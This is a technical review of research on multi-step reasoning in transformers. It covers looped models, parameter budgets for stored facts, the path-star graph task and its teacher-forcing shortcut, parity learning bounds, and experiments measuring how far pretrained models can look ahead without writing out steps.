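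Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, tested whether depth alone accounts for the benefit. Their prompt lists the edges of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node that lies up to 15 steps from a given start. They compared a block of 4 layers run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. Both pass each token through 32 layers, but the looped model has 3.2 million parameters and the ordinary one 25.7 million. The number of seeds that solved the task depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters:

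| Learning rate | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The ordinary model looked incapable of the task at the highest learning rate, but nearly always learned it at a third of that rate. Anyone who compares models of different sizes at a single learning rate could mistake such a failure for a limit of the larger model. The looped model had the advantage of learning at a wider range of rates, so its extra loops did more than add depth. It still struggled on a ring of 32 nodes, where one run solved up to six steps, another solved one and the third solved none. The ordinary model never got past one step there.

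The models also needed some depth. At the highest learning rate, no model with 8 or fewer layer passes solved the ring of 16. Doubling would need only about four passes, since every node on the ring is at most eight steps away in the shorter direction. The trained models apparently did not learn that method. In the looped models, successive nodes on the route became readable a few layers apart. One reason may be that an autoregressive model can't merge an edge with one later in the list until it reaches the later one, whereas the main model of Saparov and colleagues could read in both directions. Listing the facts in the input makes doubling possible, but a model may still learn to go step by step.

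Looped models also go step by step through facts stored in the weights. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied models released by Kohli and colleagues that have a four-layer block. The intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. A model trained with six loops reached 80% accuracy on 6-hop questions after four loops and on 12-hop questions after six. The model was using these intermediate entities, because replacing the part of a vector that represented one of them changed the later entities and the final answer accordingly. When the replacement represented the same entity reached by a different route, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

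*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that running a model for more loops than it had in training can help on harder graphs, but too many loops make it predict connections that do not exist.

### Room for the facts

Looping does not let a model store more facts. Massoli and colleagues describe earlier work which found that looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters can memorise about the same amount. So a model can have enough depth for a task but too few parameters to store the facts it needs.

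Two-hop questions may need twice the room. Since an ordinary transformer looks up the second fact in a later layer than the first, it has to store every fact in both places to be able to use it at either hop. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much information models of different sizes could learn. Earlier research had found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. For example, suppose there are 10,000 people with 17 relations each, and count only the relations:

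| What the model stores | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Each fact twice | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 38 million | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained 4-layer models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. The amount the models learned was most consistent with storing each fact twice. When the models wrote out the intermediate person first, the amount was more consistent with storing each fact once. This evidence is indirect, and probes did not find the intermediate person in the models' vectors. In the same setup, models trained only on single facts also reached about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2. If the two-copy account is right, storage limits the smaller models, and a looped model could in principle halve the storage needed by using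 one copy of the facts for both hops.

Larger models did not generalise more faithfully. In most cases, the gap between loss on new questions and loss on training questions grew with model size. The clearest exception was the largest model trained on 1,000 people, whose loss was close to zero on both sets of questions. Both losses can fall while the gap widens, so a growing gap doesn't mean that larger models did worse on new questions. Johnston and colleagues suggest that larger models may use some of their capacity to memorise answers.

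Very small models could get stuck memorising. With only 4 relations per person, each two-hop question came up 2.5 times as often in training as each single fact. The models memorised two-hop answers one by one, barely learned the single facts and never generalised, even though combining facts would have given them a lower loss. The proposed explanation is that they had no spare capacity, so they could not start learning the single facts without first getting worse at the answers they had memorised. If so, extra parameters would help by making room for the single facts during training, even though the finished solution would not need that extra room.

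### The smallest model that is enough

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, looked for the smallest model that could infer missing facts as well as any larger one. They trained transformers from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "A is the father of B". They then tested the models on missing facts that followed from the others by a rule, with ten possible answers to choose from. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather.

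After long training, the loss on missing facts first fell and then rose as models got larger, while the training loss kept falling, which means the larger models were overfitting. When the researchers measured each model at its best point in training instead of at the end, larger models could match the best smaller one, but the extra size was unnecessary. So for a fixed graph, adding parameters beyond a certain model size didn't help, and with too much training it raised the loss on missing facts.

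This sufficient size grew with the complexity of the graph, which Wang and colleagues measure by "graph search entropy". This entropy is the number of entities multiplied by the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next entity and relation on a random walk that explores the graph as widely as possible. If every entity had eight outgoing edges, each with a different relation, the uncertainty would be 3 bits for the next entity and 3 for the relation. Adding 10,000 such entities would increase the entropy by 60,000 bits.

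Across their synthetic graphs, each extra bit required about 124 more parameters, so they estimate that a model can reason over at most about 0.008 bits per parameter. Those 10,000 entities would need about 7.4 million more parameters. A linear fit explained 85% of the variation in sufficient model size and predicted close to the right size for a real knowledge graph with 14,505 entities.

The estimate of 0.008 bits per parameter is about 250 times lower than the 2 bits for memorised facts, but it is based on the entropy, or uncertainty, of a walk through the facts rather than the information in them. The models' depth and width also varied together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. However, Wang and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include random names for the entities, that the sufficient model size grows in proportion to this entropy. Their proof uses a one-layer network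 that stores an approximate set of answers for every entity, so the 0.008 figure is better read as an estimate of the storage a model needs than as a limit on how many steps it can follow.

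## Why can training miss a step that the model could represent?

In several of the experiments so far, the network that failed on a hard step was large enough to represent it. For example, Saparov and colleagues' 6-layer transformer could not search deeply when trained on random graphs, but it learned to when trained on balanced ones. In such cases, weights that solve the task exist, but gradient descent does not reach them.

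There are two main explanations. The first is teacher forcing. Because the model is given the correct earlier tokens during training, it can fit most of the answer by a shortcut, and the tokens it fits this way no longer provide any training signal about the hard step. The second is that the gradient carries almost no information about a long computation until nearly all of it is right. The two explanations imply different remedies.

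### A shortcut supplied by the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan proposed the teacher-forcing explanation and designed path-star graphs to test it. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives this small example, shown here with its edges in a new order:

4,5 / 8,2 / 1,3 / 4,9 / 2,7 / 10,6 / 4,8 / 9,1 / 5,10 — start 4, goal 7

Node 4 is the centre. One branch runs 8, 2, 7; another runs 5, 10, 6; and another runs 9, 1, 3. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

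As at the fork in the path puzzle, one token is hard to predict, here the 8. To choose it, the model has to look up what leads to 7, which is 2, and then what leads to 2, which is 8. Given the correct 8, it can find the 2 by following one edge, and the 7 by following another or by copying the goal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this way of fitting the later nodes the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

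More data would not remove the shortcut, because following the edge from the previous node gives the right answer for every later node of every path-star graph. Even an infinite dataset would contain no counterexample. More data can help when a shortcut is an accident of a limited dataset. For example, if the correct branch happened to be listed first in most training graphs, a model might learn to pick the first branch, and more graphs would correct it.

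Enough data might still teach the model to predict the first node, because a model that guesses among three branches has a loss of 1.10 on that node and keeps getting a gradient from it. The claim is only that the model learns poorly from this one token alone. The later nodes could have helped, since the path can be traced backwards one lookup at a time, from 7 to 2 and then from 2 to 8. But once the model predicts those nodes by the shortcut, their loss is close to zero, so training on them no longer helps it learn the backward steps.

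Bachmann and Nagarajan also argue that learning from the first node alone takes exponential time. Suppose the model could apply any of ten simple rules at each step, such as finding a node in the list and reading the token a certain number of places before it. If the first node is three lookups from the goal, there are 10³ combinations of rules, and if it is 18 lookups away, there are 10¹⁸. A combination with one wrong rule ends at an arbitrary node, so getting the other rules right does not lower the loss.

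They concede that a model inclined to use the same rule at every step has only ten possibilities to try, however long the path. This is a large concession, because the right rule on path-star graphs is the same at every step. Even for a model without that inclination, a thousand combinations is not many, so the number of combinations alone doesn't explain why models fail on short paths.

### Reversed and hidden answers

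Bachmann and Nagarajan tested the explanation by changing what the model sees. In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal back to the centre. In "teacherless" training, placeholders replace the answer in the model's input, so it has to predict every node from the graph alone. On the example graph, the easiest way to find each node is then:

| Node | Ordinary training | Reversed training | Teacherless training |
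|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Two lookups back from 7 | One lookup back from 2 | Two lookups back from 7 |
| 2 | One lookup forward from 8 | One lookup back from 7 | One lookup back from 7 |
| 7 | One lookup forward from 2, or copying | Copying | Copying |

Reversal removes the hard node. Teacherless training keeps it but turns the other nodes into easier versions of the same backward search.

They trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large on 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape. The test graphs had the same shape but new node numbers. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows, with path lengths that include the centre:

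| Training | Model | 2 branches, length 5 | 2 branches, length 20 | 5 branches, length 5 | 10 branches, length 5 | 20 branches, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Small | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Reversed | Small | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Reversed | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
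| Teacherless | Small | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| First node only | GPT-2 Large | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

Under ordinary training, both models did no better than picking a branch at random. Mamba, a network without the attention mechanism of transformers, failed in the same way, so attention is not the cause.

The models had learned the shortcut. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first node, the models followed that branch to its end at least about 96% of the time, except on graphs with 20 branches. Errors also did not build up along the path. Given the correct first node, the small transformer wrote paths of 40 nodes almost perfectly.

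Teacherless training is harder than the successes in the table suggest. Where the score is zero, the models usually could not fit even the training graphs. GPT-2 Large succeeded on more graph shapes than the small transformer, but it was both larger and pretrained, so either difference could be the reason. On graphs with five branches, GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes first, as expected if it was working back from the goal.

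The models in the last row of the table had to output only the first node, so they had no later nodes to copy and no shortcut to learn, but they still stayed at chance. The first node is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut, which only stops the later nodes from making it easier. Bachmann and Nagarajan interpret the result the same way, but it doesn't explain why the first node is so hard on its own.

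They found a milder effect in three-digit addition. Models learned fastest when they wrote the sum from its last digit, slowest when they wrote it in the ordinary order, and at a speed in between with teacherless training. The researchers also conjecture that a model trained on novels may not learn to plan a plot twist, because the text before the resolution already reveals what is needed to predict it. They have not tested this, and say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation has this problem at all.

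### Can an autoregressive model learn the task?

Frydenlund first proved that an autoregressive transformer can represent a solution. The proof uses RASP, a programming language in which every valid program corresponds to some transformer. Several RASP programs solve the task by following all the branches at once. The number of layers grows in proportion to the path length, or to its logarithm if there are spare tokens for storage.

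The program for an autoregressive transformer is more complicated, because the model can pass information only forwards through the list. It needs one rule for joining the two edges if 8,2 comes before 2,7, as in the example, and another if the order is reversed.

Despite the proof, transformers can fail to learn the task in training. Frydenlund trained them from scratch on two million graphs with two to five branches and paths of five nodes. When the edges were shuffled, the autoregressive models always learned to write the path in reverse, but they failed in all 11 runs of each of the other settings. They also always learned to write the path forward when the question came before the graph and the edges of each branch were kept together in order. But in that format the correct first node is always a fixed number of positions before the goal, so a model can find it without following any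 edges.

Overfitting was part of the problem. With 100 possible node numbers, the smallest graphs allow around 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal. A dataset of two million rarely contains the same graph with two different goals, so a model can tie its answer to almost any detail of the graph and ignore the goal. Frydenlund therefore showed the models each graph with several goals. With this data, a different kind of transformer, which reads the graph in both directions before writing the path, learned the three-branch graphs in up to 5 of 11 runs. It was trained with ordinary teacher forcing, which therefore made the task hard but not impossible.

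A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got ordinary autoregressive transformers to learn it on small graphs. These models had 8 layers and a width of 64, and trained on 100 million freshly generated examples. The smallest graphs now used only nine node numbers, which allows fewer than a million combinations of labelled graph and goal. The model therefore saw each combination more than a hundred times on average, with the edges in different orders, but under the original training it still performed at chance.

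One change affected only the order of the list. Frydenlund kept the edges of each branch in sequence but mixed them with edges from other branches, so that the model needed only one rule for joining edges. This made the task learnable, and shows that reading in one direction accounts for some of the difficulty. With fully shuffled edges, any of these changes also worked:

- Hiding some of the path's nodes in the model's input during training, or replacing them with random ones.
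- Having the model predict all the remaining nodes of the path at each step, instead of just the next one.
- Training on trees, in which the correct branch has side branches, and testing on ordinary path-star graphs.
- Naming a random node of the path as the goal, while still asking for the whole path.
- Mixing paths of different lengths.

Frydenlund argues that the original task gives the model too much supervision of the wrong kind. Given the correct previous node, the model can predict most of the answer by following one edge, so it gets no practice at short backward searches, which it could build up into longer ones. Each change in the list provides that practice. In the example graph, if the named node is 8, the model can copy it. If it is 2, the model needs one lookup, and if it is 7, it needs two.

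Naming a random node and mixing path lengths both leave the shortcut in place, since the model still sees the correct previous node and can follow the edge from it. Yet the model also learns to predict the first node. Removing the shortcut is therefore one way to solve the problem, but it isn't necessary. Next-token prediction with teacher forcing can teach the step with the right examples.

Another of Frydenlund's results suggests that the difficult part is following a chain of edges inside a forward pass, not choosing a branch. Some models had to begin by listing the first node of every branch together with the node at its end, in numerical order. This requires no choice, since every branch goes on the list. The models found and sorted the first nodes but couldn't match them to the correct end nodes, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

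None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs Frydenlund tried had five branches or paths of 15 nodes. The results were also fragile. Hu and colleagues had already found that naming a random node of the path did not help. When Frydenlund repeated the experiment with a fixed dataset, 100 node numbers and the question after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. The models were tiny, so these results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work in larger ones.

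### Predicting more than the next token

Frydenlund has the model predict all the remaining nodes by ranking them. At the centre of the example graph, the model has to score 8 above 2, 2 above 7, and all three above every other node. Ranking 7 near the top takes only copying, while 2 takes one lookup and 8 takes two. A single prediction thus includes the hard subgoal and easier versions of it, even though the input is the same as in ordinary training.

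Ranking worked better than the two alternatives tested. One spread the target probability evenly over the remaining nodes, and the other gave nodes further along the path smaller, hand-chosen weights. Frydenlund suspects that the hand-chosen weights were too small for the distant nodes.

According to Frydenlund, Yin and colleagues also changed the network. They trained a separate network to compress the upcoming tokens into a few vectors, and the language model learned to predict those vectors at special planning tokens before writing its answer. This gives the model information about later tokens during training without revealing the answer when people use it. A much simpler baseline, which only predicted the unordered set of nodes on the path, did nearly as well and solved the task in most cases. Both started from pretrained GPT-2 models.

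Hu and colleagues used two encoders, one for the text before a given point and one for the text after it. Ahn and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit with fewer changes to the network.

The simple baseline suggests that the gain comes mainly from training the model to predict later tokens, not from added complexity. Sudoku results from He and colleagues also suggest this, since their left-to-right model improved when it had to predict all the remaining cells but not when it only had extra computation.

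### Why being partly right earns nothing

The first node remains hard even when it is the only thing a model has to learn, and the shortcut cannot explain that. The most thoroughly studied step of this kind is parity with a hidden subset. The input is a string of *d* random bits, and the label is whether the number of 1s among a fixed subset of *k* bits is odd or even. The learner has to find the subset from the strings and labels alone.

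Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain why a partly correct guess is worthless. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a subset S is the product of its bits:

χ_S(x) = product of xᵢ over all i in S

Suppose the learner guesses a different subset T. To measure how well the guess fits, multiply it by the true label and average over all strings. Any bit that is in both subsets appears twice and cancels, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. What is left is the product of the bits that are in only one of the subsets. Each of these is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so the product averages to zero:

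average of χ_S(x) × χ_T(x) = 0 whenever S ≠ T

Suppose the task is to compute the parity of bits 3, 17 and 42 in a string of random bits. A model that predicts the parity of bits 3 and 17 is right half the time, the same as one that predicts the parity of bits 5 and 60. Accuracy therefore doesn't show that the first model has found two of the three correct bits.

The number of possible subsets of *k* bits out of *d* is *d* choose *k*, or roughly *d*^k / *k*!. With 100 bits there are 161,700 subsets of three and about 1.2 billion subsets of six. Doubling the number of bits multiplies the count by about 2^k.

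Each label rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so around 30 examples are enough, in principle, to identify a subset of six bits out of 100. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination can find the subset quickly by treating each example as an equation. The difficulty is specific to methods that learn from averages over many examples, as gradient descent does.

### The price in width, data and time

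Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, turn this into a lower bound. Let *r* be the number of parameters, *T* the number of training updates, *m* the number of examples and δ the chance of success. Leaving out logarithmic factors, gradient descent can learn every possible subset with a chance better than δ only if

r × T × m / δ > ½ × (d choose k)

The reasoning is that each gradient is nearly uncorrelated with almost all the possible parities, and *m* examples measure it only to a precision of about 1/√m. If the product on the left is too small, there is some subset whose effect never rises above the error. The run then goes exactly as it would have gone with no pattern in the labels at all. (The proof allows the errors to be the worst possible ones of that size.)

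A developer can meet this bound with a larger network, more data, longer training, or many attempts of which most fail. But the bound is a minimum, and real training often needs far more. For the parity of a hidden half of 32 bits, the right-hand side is about 300 million. A transformer with 110 million parameters exceeds that after three updates, yet a model of about that size failed to learn this parity in two million updates.

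Networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including small transformers, to compute the parity of up to four hidden bits in strings of up to 30 bits. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs at the best learning rate solved the task within 100,000 steps. The transformers trained less reliably than the other networks and needed larger batches of examples. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string length *d*, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden bits *k*.

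For most of that time the loss hardly moved, and then it dropped quickly. None of Barak and colleagues' runs finished early, as some would have if the network had been searching at random for the answer. Runs that began from the same initial weights also finished at similar times, even when they saw different examples.

The gradient contains a little information about which bits are in the hidden subset. Take a single unit that switches on when more than half of the bits are +1. The gradient for its weight on bit *i* depends on the correlation between the unit being on and the label times xᵢ. If bit *i* is in the hidden subset, xᵢ cancels out of this product, leaving a parity of *k* − 1 bits. Otherwise the product is a parity of *k* + 1 bits. The unit correlates slightly more with the smaller parity, so the weights on the hidden bits get slightly larger gradients.

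The difference is on the order of *d*^(−(k−1)/2), and measuring it takes about *d*^(k−1) examples. With *d* = 100 bits, that is about 10,000 examples for *k* = 3 hidden bits and 10 billion for *k* = 6. The gradient therefore contains a signal even before the computation is complete, but the signal fades exponentially as the computation gets longer, and a network can spend a long time amplifying it before the loss changes noticeably.

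Extra width helps in some conditions. Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 two-layer networks, between 10 and 100,000 units wide, on fixed datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, learned in fewer steps, and could learn from datasets far too small for narrow ones.

Their explanation is that width acts as a parallel search. Suppose each unit starts out connected to only 10 of 100 bits, and only three of the 100 matter. About one unit in a thousand will be connected to all three. That unit has to pick three bits out of 10 instead of 100, which takes about 100 times fewer examples. A network with several thousand units will contain a few of these units, while a network with 50 probably won't contain any.

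With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, extra width helped less. Barak and colleagues found that wider networks learned a parity in fewer steps, but only up to a certain width. This may be one reason why Saparov and colleagues, who also generated new examples throughout training, saw no clear benefit from larger models. The comparison is only suggestive, because their task was different and the parity results come from simple two-layer networks.

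More data did not always help either. In some of the narrower networks that Edelman and colleagues trained, success became less likely as the dataset grew, then more likely again.

### Supervising the steps in between

Learning becomes much easier if the training data contain the intermediate results. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove this for parity when the hidden subset is half of the bits. For example, if only bits 1, 3, 4 and 8 of an eight-bit input matter, the model learns to write the parity of bits 1 and 3, then the parity of bits 4 and 8, and then the parity of those two results, which is the final label.

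Each step now depends on just two earlier tokens. With 32 bits, the model has to learn 15 parities, counting the final answer, and for each it has to find the right pair among 500 to 1,000 possible pairs. Without the steps, it has to find one subset among 601 million.

The theorem is about a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time. With the intermediate results, the numbers of updates and examples it needs grow only as a polynomial in *d*. Without them, the number of updates that gradient descent needs grows exponentially. (This negative half assumes that each update uses the exact average gradient. Wies and colleagues note that noisier updates can learn parity efficiently from specially constructed initial weights.)

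Teacher forcing is part of the solution because it lets the model learn each step separately. When the model has to rely on its own results, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, so 15 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each give at most a 1.5% chance.

Wies and colleagues extend the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time. Any such function breaks down into simple logical operations, and the output of each can serve as an intermediate step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from the final answers alone.

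They also tried parity on a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned 32-bit parity easily when trained with the intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

A limitation is that someone has to know the intermediate results and put them in the training data, and their number grows with *d*. Wies and colleagues leave open whether just a few of them would help about as much.

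This theorem is consistent with the claim that teacher forcing hides the hard step, because the helpful tokens are in different places in the two tasks. In the parity task, the intermediate results come before the answer, while on a path-star graph, the nodes that would help predict the first node come after it. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same point about their own result, and reversed training fits this explanation because it moves the helpful nodes to the front.

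In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) generalise the difficulty beyond parity with a measure they call globality. It is roughly the smallest number of input tokens you must look at together to predict the answer better than chance, given how often each token occurs in the input. They find that transformers trained from scratch struggle to learn tasks with high globality, even if they could represent the solution.

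Choosing the first node in a path-star graph seems to be a clear case. It requires every edge of at least one branch, because if each branch is missing an edge, the remaining edges give no information about which first node leads to the goal. By this measure, the task gets harder as the branches get longer, although each lookup is trivial.

Abbe and colleagues apply the same measure to models that write out steps. Letting a model write intermediate text does not remove the barrier if training does not show it what to write. Training on complete, correct steps can overcome the barrier, but the model may generalise poorly to inputs unlike the training data. They propose a format in which each step depends only on the previous one, as in a proof by induction.

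### Which explanation fits which failure

The path-star experiments varied two things that the explanations treat differently. One is whether the shortcut is available, and the other is whether training includes easier versions of the backward search:

| | No easier versions | Easier versions included |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut available | Ordinary training: chance | Random goals or mixed lengths: learned on small graphs |
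| Shortcut removed | First node only: chance | Teacherless training: learned on some graphs |

The results in the table differ by column, whereas they would differ by row if the shortcut were the root of the problem. This suggests that the weak gradient is the more basic cause, although the experiments used different models and datasets, so the table is not a controlled comparison. The shortcut explains why ordinary training falls in the left-hand column. The answer contains tokens that could have served as easier versions, but the shortcut keeps training from using them that way.

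The weak gradient also explains failures that teacher forcing doesn't cause. In Yao and colleagues' questions about chains of facts, the model gives only the final answer, so there are no later tokens for it to copy from earlier ones. It still needed a very large number of four-hop questions unless it had learned shorter chains first. Saparov and colleagues' models also output a single node, but they learned the task when trained on a mixture of search depths. Frydenlund suggests that this mixture is why they succeeded on a task so similar to one that had seemed unlearnable.

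The shortcut is needed to explain other failures. A weak gradient would explain a bad first move in Countdown, but not why Ye and colleagues' models then often wrote the target number instead of doing the arithmetic.

The two explanations also imply different things about scale. More data or parameters don't make the shortcut less accurate, so a larger model under ordinary training still gets no help from the later tokens. It can learn the hard step from the step's own weak signal, and more data, more training and sometimes more width help it do so. But if the step behaves like parity, each additional bit it depends on multiplies the resources needed by roughly *d*. Including easier versions in the examples, or putting the intermediate results first, can reduce the resources needed from exponential to polynomial.

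Some results fit neither explanation well. For example, Trainin and colleagues' autoregressive models learned most path-star graphs when they were also trained to predict the text describing the graph. That text lists the edges in random order, so it isn't obvious why predicting it should help.

The models' failure on such small graphs is also odd. Hu and colleagues showed that a parity problem can be rewritten as a path-star graph on which the model has to find only the first node, so the general task is at least as hard as parity. But that does little to explain failure on a graph of nine nodes, where the first node is three lookups from the goal. Barak and colleagues' networks found three hidden bits among 30 within 100,000 steps, while Frydenlund's 8-layer transformers were still at chance on nine nodes after 100 million examples. Frydenlund suggested that the task is hard because the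 answer depends so heavily on a single token, the goal, but found little support for this in later experiments and left the question open.

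## How far ahead can pretrained models look without writing out steps?

Most of the models that failed on path-star graphs were tiny, and GPT-2 Large, the pretrained model that Bachmann and Nagarajan used, dates from 2019. Newer pretrained models might be better at the task. In April 2026, Xu and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. They measured how long the branches could get before each model could no longer choose the right one without writing anything down first. By their count, most models could look three to five steps ahead, and the best could look seven.

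### One length of branch at a time

The model reads a shuffled list of edges, a centre and a goal, and outputs only the number of the first node on the correct branch. On the earlier example graph with centre 4 and goal 7, the answer would be 8. The answer contains no later nodes to copy, and because all the branches look alike, the edges near the centre don't reveal which branch is correct.

A model can score well on less symmetric graphs without searching very far. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that models answering directly relied on local cues when a graph contained them, and that their accuracy depended heavily on how many edges led into each candidate answer.

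Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs with the same lookahead and number of branches. A lookahead of 5 means that each branch has five nodes beyond the centre, so finding the first node on the correct branch takes four lookups back from the goal. A model that makes only three lookups outputs the second node instead, which counts the same in the loss as any other wrong answer. The training set contains no shorter branches on which two or three lookups would have been enough.

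They left out a lookahead of 2, which takes only one lookup. A transformer can do that lookup with an induction head, an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what is next to it, so success would be little evidence of planning.

### What counts as success

Chance depends on the number of branches, *k*, so Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a "skill" score:

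skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill score of 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill score of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

Xu and colleagues tested each lookahead with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model counts as reaching a lookahead if, for at least one of these branch counts, guessing would match its accuracy less than once in 100,000 tries. This test is lenient because one success out of five is enough and the accuracy can be far from perfect. But it can also be too strict when there are few test graphs. They used only 100 per setting for the OpenAI models, so with ten branches a model needed 26% accuracy to count as better than chance.

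### From three steps to seven

The deepest lookahead that each model reached was as follows:

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Deepest lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 100 | 5 |
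| GPT-5.4, no examples in the prompt | none | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | none | 7 |

The small success in the first row is consistent with earlier work that reported only failure. The shortest paths that Bachmann and Nagarajan tried have a lookahead of 4 by this count, and the small transformer also fails at that lookahead.

OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could only prompt it, with its reasoning switched off. They treat its result of 7 as a lower bound on what it could learn, because fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting on every other model they compared. The gain was usually small. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B both reached 4 with three examples in the prompt and 5 after fine-tuning. Some of what Xu and colleagues call discovery in these models may therefore be an ability from pretraining that fine-tuning made reliable.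 It would be surprising if GPT-4o had learned a chain of four lookups from scratch on 100 graphs.

The figure of five for GPT-5.4 without examples is too low. At a lookahead of 6 with ten branches, its skill of 0.17 corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 100, one short of the threshold. Across all five branch counts at this lookahead, it answered about 207 of 500 questions correctly, compared with about 138 expected from guessing. So the model could look six steps ahead some of the time, but the test was too small to detect it.

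### More branches, few extra steps

Qwen2.5-7B has over 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer and has been pretrained as well, but it reached the same lookahead. What it gained was the ability to handle more branches. These are the skill scores of the trained models at the deepest lookahead each one reached, leaving out Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model and lookahead | 2 branches | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
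|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B, 5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o, 5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Graph size doesn't explain the failures. GPT-4o fails on a 13-node graph with two branches and a lookahead of 6, but solves a 31-node graph with ten branches and a lookahead of 3.

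Training usually went through two stages. The model first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy up to chance. Its accuracy then either jumped to almost 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorised its training graphs. With ten branches, the small transformer never finished the first stage, which is why its score was negative. The pretrained models always finished the first stage and failed only in the second.

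Each run in the table seems to have had some chance of finding the procedure, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues with hundreds of random seeds. At a lookahead of 5, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four or five branches but not with two or three, and GPT-4o failed only with four. If the number of branches were the obstacle, one would expect the failures to be in the settings with the most branches. Xu and colleagues give a single score per setting, so one can't estimate these chances well. If Qwen3-32B had the same 40% chance at a lookahead of 6 as its two successes out of five suggest at 5, it would still fail all five runs about 8% of the time. For GPT-4o, with four successes out of five, the figure is 0.03%, so its drop between 5 and 6 is much more convincing.

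### More layers, more width, more graphs

To check whether the transformer was too small, Xu and colleagues changed one property at a time. They tried 16 and 32 layers instead of 8, widths of 256 and 512 instead of 128, and 2, 4 and 8 attention heads instead of 1. Every version stayed at chance at a lookahead of 4. At a lookahead of 3, the models with 8 heads or a width of 512 could not solve graphs with five branches, which the original model could.

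This makes a shortage of layers an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence that size doesn't help at all, because every version used the same learning rate. In Sesodia and colleagues' ring experiments, a 32-layer model failed completely at one learning rate and nearly always succeeded at a lower one.

There is less evidence on the effect of data. Xu and colleagues write that more data failed to overcome the limit in the open models, but their appendix lists only one training-set size for each model. The larger models were also trained on fewer graphs, from 10,000 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to 2,000 for the 32-billion ones and 100 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the fewest graphs and still got as far as any fine-tuned model, so the amount of data can't explain why the larger models did better, though they might have done better still with more.

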